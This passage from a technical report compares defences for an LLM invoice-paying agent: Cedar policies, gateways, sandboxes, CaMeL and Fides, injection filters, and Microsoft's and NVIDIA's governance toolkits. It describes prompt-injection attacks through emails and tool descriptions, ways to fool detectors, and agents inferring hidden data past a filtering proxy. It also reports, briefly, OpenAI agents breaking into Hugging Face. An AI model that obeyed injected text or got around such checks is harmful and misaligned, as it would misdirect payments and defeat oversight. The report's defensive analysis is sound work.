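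In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) tested whether models could write a correct policy in one attempt, without corrections from a solver. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar in at least 97% of 375 test scenarios, but only about a third of their policies were correct. The team also trained two small open models on several thousand checked examples, with feedback from the solver on the models' mistakes.

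| Method | Test | Correct policies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, one attempt | RAISE, 375 scenarios | 30.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | RAISE, 375 scenarios | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after RAISE training, one attempt | RAISE, 375 scenarios | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after RAISE training, one attempt | RAISE, 375 scenarios | 48.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna, working alone | AutoCedar, 200 tasks | 66.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna with AutoCedar | AutoCedar, 200 tasks | 89.0% |

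The percentages from the two tests are not comparable because the tasks differ. RAISE also marks a policy as wrong if it fails any check, and the two frontier models passed about 70% of the individual checks. AutoCedar generated those checks, so some of them may be wrong. The trained models also had an advantage because their training examples came from the same process, and they may have learned to interpret ambiguous requirements in the same way.

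After the first stage of its training, the smaller Qwen model's success rate rose from 42.9% to 64% when it received descriptions of its failed checks and examples of wrong decisions. Telling it only that it had failed added two percentage points. Training on one organisation's rules helped even more. After about a thousand examples from a synthetic organisation with six actions, the model wrote correct policies for 243 of 256 new combinations of rules.

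A typical error in RAISE involves a payment rule. Finance managers may pay invoices only during business hours, and the invoices must be approved unless the manager is on the company network. A policy that treats the network exception as a separate permission is valid Cedar, but it also lets managers on the network pay at midnight. The exception should waive only the approval requirement.

The schema can cause similar errors. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a music service where band members may download their own album. If the schema records only that a user is a "band member", the policy lets members of any band download it.

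The invoice agent's Cedar policy has the same flaw. The `inRegister` field shows that an account belongs to an approved supplier, but not that it belongs to the supplier on the purchase order. A dishonest supplier could pose as another in an email and redirect that supplier's payment to its own registered account. The policy still passes validation, and the proof about the 5,000-euro limit is still correct. To fix this, the company has to add the supplier to both the order and the account in the schema, and change the policy to require that the two suppliers match.

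### Choosing a language

Cedar best fits the invoice agent's payment rule because the rule depends on a few facts about each payment, and it is worth proving that its limit always holds. For the daily cap, the company should keep the total in the payment service and pass it to Cedar, because a cap in AgentCore's version of Dogwood would reset with every session. The service must also reserve each amount before sending the payment, so that two simultaneous payments cannot both use the same remaining budget.

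OPA makes sense for a company that already runs it, or whose rules must process complicated data, such as by adding up the lines of an invoice. Without a solver, the company must test its rules thoroughly, including with amounts just above and below the limit and requests with missing fields.

OpenFGA is better suited to deciding which clerk may see which purchase order, especially in a company with many departments and frequent staff changes. The company could use OpenFGA for purchase orders and Cedar for payments, but it would then have to maintain two systems. Dogwood is most useful for rules about the sequence of steps within one session, such as requiring a lookup before a payment.

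If a language model drafts the policy, someone in finance should first list example payments with the correct decision for each. The list should include a payment to the wrong registered supplier, since neither the validator nor a proof about the limit would reveal that mistake.

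## Checking each action before it takes effect

An operator can put the enforcement point, which stops a denied payment, inside the agent program, between the agent and its tools, or around the process in which a tool runs.

### A hook inside the agent program

Some agent programs offer hooks, which run an outside script at a fixed moment, such as just before a tool call. The script receives the tool's name and arguments and returns a decision. Anthropic's *hooks as approval gates*, a page from a course on Claude, describes a script that checks software releases. The script allows every release to the development server, but asks a person before any release to the staging server that doesn't come from the main branch.

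Sage, Gen's open-source program, uses hooks in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. According to Help Net Security, it intercepts shell commands, web requests and file writes. It extracts web addresses, file paths and package names from each call, compares them with local rules and online reputation services, and then allows the call, asks the user or denies it. These checks suit a coding agent, but Sage could check little in a call to the invoice agent's payment tool, because a fraudster's account number looks like any other.

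Sage also fails open, meaning it allows the call if its own check breaks down. Gen Digital defends this in *Sage* on the grounds that security should never interrupt the user's work. A developer may accept this, but a payment system shouldn't fail open, since anyone who could crash the check could then send money.

Prismor, another open-source hook for coding agents, starts its rules in observe mode, which only logs what they find, and the user chooses which ones to enforce (Pogorelec, 2026, *Prismor*). This lets a company see how many ordinary calls a rule would block, but the rules block nothing until the company enforces them. Prismor's maker rates its "dev-safe" preset at 31% coverage and 9% friction, and the strictest preset, which cuts off the network and the shell, at 100% coverage and 90% friction.

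A hook can check the exact tool call before it runs, but not what happens afterwards. If the model runs `python pay.py`, the hook receives only that command, not the transfer the script makes. The hook also runs on the same machine as the program it controls, often under the same user account. Complete mediation therefore requires the agent program to send every tool call through the hook, and the operator to ensure that no tool can edit the hook or its settings.

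### A gateway between the agent and its tools

A gateway is a separate program that receives the agent's tool calls and forwards the permitted ones. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* describes an open-source example from the security company Tuskira. The agent connects to it as if it were an MCP server and sends a gateway key and the name of a profile that lists permitted tools. If the profile doesn't include the requested tool, the gateway logs the call and returns an error. Otherwise, the gateway takes the real credential from an encrypted store and adds it to the outgoing request, so the agent never holds it.

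Tuskira's gateway also hides forbidden tools from the agent's list. It checks the profile again when the agent calls a tool, in case an injected instruction names one the agent was never shown.

Two defaults can weaken this protection. First, a new gateway key isn't tied to a profile, so whoever holds the key can request any profile. If the checking agent's key leaked, a thief could use the invoice agent's profile to get its payment tool. To prevent this, the company has to bind each key to one profile. Second, the demonstration setup stores the text that agents exchange with their models, up to 1 MiB per message, so that the gateway's console can display it. For the invoice agent, this would create a second copy of supplier emails and bank details that an attacker could steal. The company can turn this storage off with one setting.

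A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports this limit in its own system for checking tool calls, which operators can install in two ways. The proxy version works without any change to the agent, but misses tools built into the agent program. The library version covers those too, but a developer has to add it to the agent's code. For complete mediation, the gateway must hold the only copy of the bank credential, and the network must block every direct route from the agent to the bank.

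### A sandbox around the process

A sandbox restricts what a running program can reach, regardless of which tool call started it. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) puts each MCP server in its own container, an isolated environment with a separate view of files and network. A manifest lists the general capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or opening network connections. When the server starts, the user narrows these to particular directories and hosts, and the container blocks everything else.

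Such a container would stop the altered purchase-order server from sending out copies of orders. Bühler and colleagues similarly tested a server that steals a private key. When they blocked only its network access, the server read the key but couldn't send it, and restricting its file access as well kept it from reading the key. AgentBound also stopped two servers that secretly switched to a different host. It did not stop an SQL injection, because the server was supposed to use that database.

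Bühler and colleagues had language models draft the manifests for 296 popular servers and asked the developers of 96 to check them. Most developers never replied, so the reported accuracy of 80.9% rests on only 21 verdicts, of which 17 were favourable. A more informative check compared the drafts with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers, and 787 of 816 entries matched. Most of the errors were missing capabilities, which would stop a server from doing part of its job but wouldn't give it extra access.

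The containers added less than half a second to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each later operation. They depend on Docker, which runs them, and on the Linux kernel to keep processes apart. AgentBound installs the server's package before it switches on the network restrictions, so a malicious installation script would briefly have unrestricted network access. A company can avoid this by building the container in advance from the package it has approved.

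| | Hook | Gateway | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Tool name and arguments, before the call runs | Calls and results that pass through it | Files, network hosts and other system resources |
| What it misses | What a script or server does once it has started | Built-in tools and direct connections | Whether a request to a permitted host is a fraud |
| What complete mediation requires | Every tool call triggers the hook, and no tool can alter it | No other route to the service, and no other copy of the credential | Every process runs inside, and none can break out |

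For payments, the gateway is the most important of the three because it can read the account number and withhold the credential. The sandbox makes the gateway harder to bypass. Hooks are most useful for the agent's built-in tools, such as a shell, which neither Tuskira's gateway nor a container around an MCP server would cover.

### One payment through the gateway

Tuskira's profiles decide which tools an agent may call. To stop the email with the changed bank details, the company also needs a gateway that checks the arguments. Suppose it has built one, given it the only bank credential and connected it to Cedar. The model reads the hostile email and asks for a payment:

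1. The agent program sends the gateway a `pay` call with order 1183, an amount of 4,800 euros and the attacker's account.
2. The gateway takes the agent's identity from the certificate on the connection. It ignores any identity in the call itself, which the model could have written.
3. The gateway reads the call into fixed fields and rejects it if a field is missing, unknown or malformed.
4. The gateway looks up the supplier on order 1183, the supplier's registered account, the amount still owed and the total paid that day.
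5. Cedar receives these facts with the call. The account doesn't belong to the supplier on the order, so Cedar denies the payment.
6. The gateway records the denial and returns an error. The bank never receives a request.

If the account and amount had been correct, the gateway would have attached the credential and sent the bank exactly the values Cedar had checked. The gateway must not let the agent resend the values, because they could change after the check.

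The gateway should fail closed, meaning it denies the payment whenever it can't complete a check. If the supplier register doesn't respond in step 4, the payment waits. Cedar skips a rule that causes an error, so the gateway also has to deny the payment if Cedar reports an error. An outage will delay genuine payments, but the company can usually make up for a late payment more easily than it can recover a fraudulent one.

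Besides allowing or denying a call, the gateway needs to be able to hold it. For example, it holds a payment of 9,000 euros until finance decides. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the call expires if nobody answers before the deadline.

It's less clear how much to tell the agent about a refusal. Progent returns an explanation so that the model can correct its call and finish the task. Millstone and colleagues return only a general failure message, because a detailed reason would help an attacker work out the rules. The gateway could tell the agent that the account doesn't match the order, which reveals little, and record the other details only in the log.

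Failing closed doesn't help if the connection breaks after the bank has received the request. The gateway can't determine whether the bank has made the payment, and retrying could pay the supplier twice. Each payment therefore needs a unique reference so the bank or payment service can recognise a repeat and refuse it.

### Testing the checks with AgentDojo

Researchers often measure such defences with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. Each test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a certain account. The attacker's instructions appear in data that a tool returns. The benchmark records how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task (its utility).

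The original results in *AgentDojo* (2024) are out of date, but they show why both task completion and attack success rate matter. GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks when not under attack, and 47.7% of the attacks on it succeeded. Weaker models often have trouble following any instructions, including an attacker's. Command-R+, for example, had an attack success rate below 1%, but it completed only a quarter of the tasks.

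Progent checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver then checks whether each change only narrows what the agent may do. If it does, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, somebody has to approve it. In the experiments, 6% of the changes needed approval.

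With GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in utility. In this test, the system approved every request to expand the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that only feed the agent false information about hotels, because they don't consider these attacks realistic. But a false invoice works in much the same way, so the 1.0% figure is little evidence of how well Progent stops that kind of fraud.

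Other researchers have since tested Progent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded when people wrote the rules, and that the agent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks while under attack. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks on a new benchmark, but that the agent completed only 69.2% of the legitimate tasks. Rules that list what is permitted tend to block anything their author didn't foresee.

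Newer models resist many of AgentDojo's standard attacks without added protection. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), none of 20 banking attacks succeeded against either of two current models, so a gateway could not reduce the number of successful attacks. It still blocked seven calls in which the models had started to do what the attacker wanted. It also reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80%, because it refused a genuine first payment to a new payee. The invoice agent would have the same problem with every new supplier until someone in finance added the supplier's account to the register.

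A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates attacks tailored to the system it is testing. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, these attacks succeeded in 66.7% of the banking tasks that left the most decisions to the agent, and in 13.9% of those where the user had specified everything. A request such as "Pay this week's invoices" is much closer to the first kind of task.

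### Checking what comes back as well

Progent checks what an agent sends. Millstone and colleagues also filter what the agent receives, using a proxy that removes forbidden records and fields before the model can read them. The owner of the data sets the maximum access, and the agent's own policy can only reduce that access.

They tested the proxy on 71 tasks with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for managing work requests. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. A run counted as a security failure if protected data reached the model, if the answer contained a protected value or if a forbidden change went through. This is broader than AgentDojo's attack success rate, so the figures aren't comparable. The full experiment had 3,621 runs, and the table shows its main comparison:

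| Result, all four models | No security instructions | Six security rules in the prompt | Same rules plus the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task completed | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With the rules in the prompt, exact protected values appeared in far fewer of the agents' answers, but the model had usually read those values before answering. A second model that reviewed each answer also came too late to prevent this.

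The fall in completed tasks is larger than it would be in ordinary work, because Millstone and colleagues chose tasks in which the policy should intervene. Ten of the 71 were requests for something the proxy was meant to refuse. Only five should have passed through unchanged, too few to show how often the proxy would interfere with a normal request.

Four answers revealed an email address that the proxy had removed, which the agents had worked out from the person's name and the company's usual address format. In another run, an agent searched the hidden email field for different words and inferred its contents from the number of matches. Similarly, if the gateway hid suppliers' account numbers from the invoice agent but let it search by them, repeated searches could reveal a number digit by digit.

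### When a permitted call carries an attacker's data

One attack in the AgentBound tests came from a server that only told the time. Its tool description contained an instruction to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer to the attacker's address. The model would then pass that address to a separate, legitimate server, which would contact its usual host and send the money. AgentBound allowed this because every program stayed within its permissions, and the harmful part was one argument in an otherwise normal call.

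Checking arguments helps only if the checker has the correct values to compare them with. For `pay`, the gateway can compare the account with the supplier register. But suppose the invoice agent is also allowed to update the register, through a tool called `update_supplier`. The hostile email leads the model to replace the supplier's account number, and the gateway allows the change because the tool is permitted and the new number is valid. The next payment then passes every check, because the register now contains the attacker's account.

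Confidential data can leak the same way. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) points out that permission for a single call doesn't cover the content of its arguments. If the agent is allowed to email a supplier, an injected instruction could put another supplier's prices in the message, even though the tool and recipient are both correct.

To catch these cases, the system has to know where each value came from.

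### Tracking where values come from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. The first sees the user's request but none of the emails or other untrusted data. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program. The second model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but can't call tools. For one invoice, a simplified plan might look like this:

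```python
email  = read_email("invoice")
fields = extract(email, ["order", "account"])
order  = get_purchase_order(fields.order)
pay(order=fields.order, account=fields.account, amount=order.amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and attaches a record of origin to each value. Before each tool call, it compares these records with a policy. The company's policy for `pay` could treat the three values as follows:

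| Value | Where it came from | May `pay` use it? |
|---|---|---|
| `fields.order` | Email | Yes, to identify the order |
| `fields.account` | Email | No |
| `order.amount` | Order database | Yes |

The interpreter stops at the last line because the account number came from the email. It would stop even if the number looked genuine and the email contained no suspicious wording. A better plan would look up the supplier named on the order and take the account number from the register. Applying the same policy to `update_supplier` would keep the attacker's number out of the register.

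Writing the policy still takes some judgement. Strictly speaking, the amount also depends on the email, because the agent used the order number in the email to look up the order. If the policy rejected everything an email had influenced, the agent could never pay an invoice. Under the policy in the table, an attacker could still get a genuine supplier paid early, but couldn't redirect the money.

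CaMeL guarantees that text in an email can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the email. The values extracted from the email can still be false, and if the plan contains a choice, such as "if the invoice is overdue, pay it today", the email can influence which branch the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents' plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo, so an attacker would have many more choices to influence.

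The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap in how CaMeL handles errors. When a plan fails, CaMeL starts again with a new plan and treats it as free of outside influence, although the error message that shaped it may contain untrusted data.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces Fides, which keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. Fides labels every piece of data with whether it is trustworthy (integrity) and who may receive it (confidentiality). If a tool returns something less trustworthy than what the model has read so far, Fides stores it under a variable name and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents, and the labels stay attached.

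In the invoice system, the model might see that `email_7` has arrived and pass it to the checking agent. If the model has to read the email itself, Fides treats its later decisions as untrusted too, and a policy can refuse any resulting payment. The agent can therefore adjust its plan as it works, which CaMeL's fixed program makes difficult.

The protection depends on accurate labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so the researchers had to infer them from the tasks. A company would have to label each of its own data sources. If it labelled the supplier register as trusted, but agents could copy account numbers into it from emails, Fides would accept an attacker's account number.

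Tracking origins can stop an agent from completing much of its ordinary work. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on. With them off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded. *Agent-Sentry* reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed 31% of tasks, and that a run took 26.6 seconds, compared with 4.3 for Progent.

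Both comparisons come from teams with competing systems, and a different set of policies could change the results. The loss may not be inherent in the approach. Randori, the system in *The LLMbda Calculus*, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. An agent that pays invoices repeats a few steps, so its operator can write a plan and a policy for those steps and test them thoroughly. A general assistant would lose more because it may receive any request.

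### Filters that guess whether text is malicious

A prompt-injection filter reads incoming text and estimates whether it contains an attack. It is easy to add, because it needs no labels and no knowledge of the agent's tools. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, compared three open-source filters on 11,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts:

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
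|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, with improvements by Gakh and Bahsi | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0% |

LLM Guard and Vigil use the same trained classifier, and much of the difference in their results comes from how they use its score. LLM Guard raises an alarm whenever the score passes a fixed threshold. In this test, Vigil usually raised one only if the text also resembled an entry in its database of known attacks. This extra condition removed the false alarms but let more unfamiliar attacks through.

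At LLM Guard's false-positive rate, a company that receives 200 invoices a week would have to review about 25 harmless ones. Vigil would flag no harmless invoices but would miss about one attack in six, and an attacker can send more than one email. These estimates assume that the tools perform as well on invoices as on the test prompts, which is doubtful because every attack in the test was a user's direct request for the application's secret instructions, not a command hidden in a document.

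Shi and colleagues tested the same classifier on AgentDojo, where the attacks do arrive through tools. They found that it missed many attacks and raised many false alarms, and that two other detectors did no better. A filter that catches nearly every attack in one collection can therefore perform poorly on another.

Attackers can also adapt their wording. Vigil's pattern rules missed attacks that used the word "disobey", which they didn't include. Rebuff uses a language model to score each text, and Gakh and Bahsi fooled it by adding a fake score and a harmless second text to the end of an attack. The model rated the harmless text, and the attack went through. A stronger model did not fix this.

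A stricter filter can reduce task completion as much as the controls described above. *AutoDojo* reports that on AgentDojo, the filter PIGuard reduced the success rate of standard attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from below 10% to zero, but completed tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the benchmark generated new attacks against the filtered system, 8.2% succeeded, a higher rate than the standard attacks had achieved without a filter.

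LLM Guard and Vigil no longer have active maintainers, so a company that wants a filter should choose another and test it on its own emails. The filter could send suspicious invoices to a clerk before the agent reads them. The gateway should still apply the same payment rules to every invoice, because an email that passes the filter may contain the attacker's account number.

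## Choosing an agent governance framework

The company now has a Cedar policy, SPIRE for identities, a sandbox for its MCP servers and a gateway that holds the bank credential. These parts come from different projects, and someone has to connect and maintain them. An agent governance framework combines such controls, usually with approval workflows, logs and a way to shut an agent down.

A packaged governance framework is most useful to a company with many agents. Microsoft, which makes one, describes customers who had each assembled their own classifiers and checks. Hooks differ between agent programs, so a security team has to rewrite the same rule for each one. Agents can share a general policy engine such as OPA, but it has no built-in concept of when in an agent's run to apply a rule or which facts to collect first. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), who also work for a vendor, similarly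 argue in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* that separate controls duplicate rules and enforce them unevenly.

The invoice company has only two agents and one dangerous tool, so it has little duplication to remove. A company with forty agents built on several agent programs would gain much more from writing its payment limit once.

### What Microsoft's toolkit contains

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) in April 2026 under the MIT licence, with versions for five programming languages. Its policy engine intercepts a tool call before it runs and applies rules written in Cedar, Rego or YAML, a plain-text format for settings. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) describes a classifier that also looks for dangerous aims, such as destroying data, however the agent words them. The engine can block the call, ask people to approve it or lower the agent's trust level.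 An approval rule can require two approvers within 30 minutes, which would suit the invoice agent's larger payments. The classifier would help less, because a payment to a fraudster looks like the agent's normal work.

Companies can install the other parts separately:

| Part | What it does | Limit for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Gives each agent a decentralised identifier, a signing key and a responsible person | A hostile email can still mislead a correctly identified agent |
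| Circuit breaker | Restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy | One fraudulent payment may not trigger it |
| Saga | Reverses earlier steps when a later one fails | The bank may be unable to reverse a transfer |
| Plugin signing | Checks a plugin's signature and manifest | A publisher can sign a malicious update |
| Compliance mapping | Grades the installation against frameworks such as the EU AI Act | A good grade doesn't show that an attack would fail |

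The circuit breaker is better at catching a malfunction than a single fraud. At 200 invoices a week and four tool calls per invoice, the agent makes 800 calls a week. If the breaker measured a whole week, it would act only after more than eight violations. A fraudulent payment that the policy allows wouldn't count as a violation. An attacker could also send emails that provoke many forbidden payments, which would get the agent restricted and delay genuine payments.

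### Trust scores and execution rings

AGT gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which determines its execution ring. The idea comes from processors, which give the operating system's core more privileges than ordinary programs. mosiddi lists these default rings:

| Ring | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 or more | Use the full system and change policies |
| 1 | 700 to 899 | Coordinate other agents and use more powerful tools |
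| 2 | 400 to 699 | Use standard tools within its assigned scope |
| 3 | Below 400 | Read only, inside a sandbox |

New agents start in ring 3 and move up as their trust scores rise. An agent's score falls if it goes without positive signals, so the invoice agent might lose permissions over a long holiday. Operators can change the thresholds and the number of rings.

The score combines five dimensions through an exponential moving average, according to Pico, in *Why Microsoft's Trust Score Validates the Gap It Can't Fill*. Such an average gives the newest observation a fixed weight and the old score the rest. Suppose the weight is 10%, the invoice agent has a score of 950, and it then makes a fraudulent payment that earns a rating of zero:

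```text
new score = 0.9 × 950 + 0.1 × 0 = 855
```

The agent drops only from ring 0 to ring 1. A larger weight would lower the score faster, but it would also penalise an agent more for one harmless error. With either weight, the score changes after the payment.

To justify using the score to grant permissions, Microsoft would need to show that agents with higher scores cause less harm later. Microsoft's *Security* page lists a document on how it calibrates the score and its thresholds. Neither the launch announcement nor mosiddi's account compares scores with later incidents. One useful experiment would be to attack agents with high and low scores and check whether the high-scoring agents resist more often.

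An agent's past behaviour may not predict how it will handle fraud. If it has paid 500 honest invoices, that is mostly evidence that the invoices were honest. If its model and tools haven't changed, a fraudulent email with new bank details could mislead it on the 501st invoice as easily as on the first. A fall in a score based on past behaviour could still reveal a faulty update that causes many forbidden calls. A company could therefore use the score to remove permissions, but it shouldn't let a high score unlock payments.

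### Where the checks run

An operator can add AGT to the agent program as middleware, which is code that runs between the program's steps. According to Microsoft (2026), AGT's policy checks, tool restrictions, detection of rogue behaviour and audit log run "in the same process" as the agent. This makes setup easier, but malicious code in that process could skip or change the checks. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* therefore calls the toolkit application-layer middleware, not operating-system isolation, and recommends containers and network rules around it.

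AGT can also run in a sidecar (a separate container beside the agent) or between the agent and its MCP servers. Code in the agent's process then can't alter the policy engine directly. But if the agent program still holds the bank credential, it can make payments without going through the sidecar.

The same condition applies to the toolkit's new policy layer, which Microsoft announced in June. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines eight points where the agent program should request a decision, from startup to shutdown, including before and after each tool call. The layer returns a verdict such as "allow", "deny" or "escalate", and denies the action if its own code fails. The agent program must enforce the verdict and supply all the facts, such as the running total for the daily cap, because the layer stores nothing between calls.

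A setup mistake can disable AGT without any attack. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists several that Periculo, an outside red team, found. If a developer installs the toolkit but loads no policies, it allows every action, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Rules that match exact tool names also miss a payment tool registered under another name. AGT's strict mode addresses both problems by denying any action that isn't explicitly permitted. The company should switch it on and then confirm that a forbidden payment fails.

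### What has changed since April

The toolkit has changed quickly, and some parts didn't work at launch as the announcement suggested. According to Microsoft's release notes for version 3.6.0, from May, the execution rings were "previously stubs" (placeholders) and now enforce real boundaries. The same release added a ready-made sidecar and hash checks for downloaded plugins. Version 3.5.0, also from May, introduced call limits shared across all agents in a workflow, so one limit could cover three copies of the invoice agent.

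In June, version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five and fixed several authorisation bypasses, as well as ways to escape the toolkit's in-process sandbox. Eight days later, version 4.1.0 added policy conditions based on time and cost, and signature checks when agents register.

Microsoft said at launch that it hoped to move the project to a foundation, where other organisations would help govern it. That hadn't happened when Rubinlake wrote *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside assessment, after the June releases. Rubinlake also counted 265 open issues and found that one maintainer did most of the work. The packages were still in public preview, so a company using them might have to change its own code after an update.

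### Three claims about the toolkit

Microsoft called AGT the first toolkit to address all ten OWASP risks. Its mapping of components to risks shows that the designers considered every risk, but not that the components stop the attacks. At launch, the toolkit's defence against unexpected code execution was its execution rings, which were still placeholders.

The claim is also weak for goal hijacking, the first risk on the list. The mapping assigns this risk to the intent classifier, but Microsoft lists as a limitation that AGT does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. Nor does AGT recognise a harmful sequence of individually permitted actions, such as reading a customer database and posting the contents to a chat channel. For misplaced human trust, the mapping relies on an approval workflow, but Microsoft (2026) reports that its red team exploited bypasses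 of human approval more consistently than any other failure in a year of testing agents. That finding covers agents in general, not AGT specifically. To test the OWASP claim, evaluators could run attacks in all ten categories with and without the toolkit, and measure the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

The claim about speed is much easier to accept. Microsoft reports that 99% of policy decisions take less than 0.1 milliseconds. That figure covers only evaluating the rules, not fetching an account number from the supplier register or waiting for finance. It is the toolkit's full overhead only when a single agent and its checks share a process, which is also the arrangement with the weakest isolation. Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds for each governed exchange between agents on a network, mostly for signatures and network travel. Even 50 milliseconds would hardly matter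 to an agent that waits seconds for its model, though none of these figures measure whether the decisions are correct.

The launch announcement also mentions more than 9,500 tests. Developers need such tests to notice when a change breaks something. But a test usually calls one function directly, so it can pass even if the running system never calls that function.

An independent code review, flyingpenguin's *Authentication Bypass in Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit at 573f989*, found this problem when it examined one version of the code in all five languages. Functions for verifying an agent's identity existed and had tests, but the code that handled live requests never called them. The policy engine and the log therefore relied on an unverified name. In the invoice system, the checking agent could have claimed to be the invoice agent and received its permissions and trust score.

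The June releases changed several identity checks, but their notes don't mention this review. flyingpenguin suggests testing any framework by sending the running system an unsigned request and seeing whether it refuses. Rubinlake cites another outside analysis that published 15 ways around AGT's controls but called its architecture sound on paper. These reviews identify particular weaknesses, but they don't measure how many attacks the toolkit stops.

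### How OpenShell confines an agent

NVIDIA's OpenShell puts the agent inside a sandbox and enforces the operator's rules from outside the agent's process. NVIDIA describes it as a runtime with kernel-level isolation, meaning the operating system's core enforces the limits. The operator writes a YAML policy listing the files, network destinations and credentials the agent may use. OpenShell denies permissions by default, and its privacy router controls where the agent's data may go.

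Each sandbox has its own container, and the policy engine intercepts every outgoing connection to check its destination and the program making it. The engine can also distinguish types of web request. In a demonstration by NVIDIA, a sandboxed program can read from GitHub's interface, but the policy engine blocks it from creating an issue there. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw run without modification, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page. The log records the destination, program and reason for each decision.

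The rules apply to the whole container, so they also cover any script the agent starts. If the foreign-tax skill tried to contact the bank directly, OpenShell could block the connection, whereas AGT's middleware might detect only the command that started the script. The agent would have to break out of the sandbox to change the rules. Brenner Axiom's *NVIDIA OpenShell* (March 2026) describes the software as necessary but insufficient and calls for outside security audits and better support for several customers on one system.

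### The wider NVIDIA platform

In September 2026, NVIDIA combined OpenShell with a component called Sentry in its Open Agent Safety Platform. *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the platform as free and open source, with controls for agents, the computing resources they use and the underlying hardware.

A company can use OpenShell by itself. Ecosyste.ms lists its code under the open-source Apache-2.0 licence. NVIDIA has optimised OpenShell for its own Vera processors, but the software also runs on Intel's. OpenShell doesn't include the machines that the hardware controls protect, and its licence doesn't cover Sentry. A buyer should check Sentry's licence, hardware requirements and support costs before relying on those controls.

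*Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* (Kobie, 2026) reports NVIDIA's Justin Boitano as saying that the company's safety platform could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into the model-hosting site Hugging Face if frontier labs had used it early on for model evaluation. Anthropic, Palantir and other companies support the platform, but their support does not replace testing its controls.

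### The invoice agent in both designs

Suppose the company adds AGT to the invoice agent's program and loads its Cedar policy. The hostile email arrives, and the model generates a tool call to pay 4,800 euros to the attacker's account. AGT can read the account number in that call. If the program also gives AGT the registered account of the supplier on the order, the policy can deny the payment.

In OpenShell, the company permits connections to the mailbox, the purchase-order server and the payment service. The fraudulent request comes from the right program and goes to a permitted destination, so these rules let it through. Limiting the type of web request wouldn't help, because genuine and fraudulent payments use the same type. When MCP runs over HTTP, it also sends every tool call as a POST request, so a rule about request types can't distinguish reading an order from changing it.

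The opposite happens with the altered purchase-order server, which secretly copies orders to an outside address. AGT checks the call and perhaps the result, but both look normal, so AGT misses the copying. If the company runs that server in an OpenShell sandbox too, the sandbox's policy can block the outside address.

| | AGT | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Connect it to the agent program and write rules for tool calls | Run the agent in a sandbox and list permitted files and destinations |
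| Main dependencies | An adapter for the agent program, or custom code; the core needs no cloud service | Container software; the March 2026 version also ran a small Kubernetes cluster inside Docker |
| Missing rules | Allows everything if no policies are loaded, unless strict mode is on | Denies access by default |
| Error in a policy check | Denies the action | Should block the connection, which the company needs to test |
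| Check stops running | In a sidecar, the outcome depends on how the agent program handles a missing answer | Connections should fail because they all pass through the policy engine |

For either design, the company should stop the policy engine during a trial and ask the agent to pay a test account. If the payment succeeds, the agent can bypass the check.

The company could use OpenShell and AGT together, since Microsoft lists an OpenShell integration for AGT. But the company's gateway already checks each payment and withholds the bank credential, so adding all of AGT would duplicate the gateway's rules and bring in a trust score the company doesn't need. Adding OpenShell would limit what a malicious server or skill could reach.

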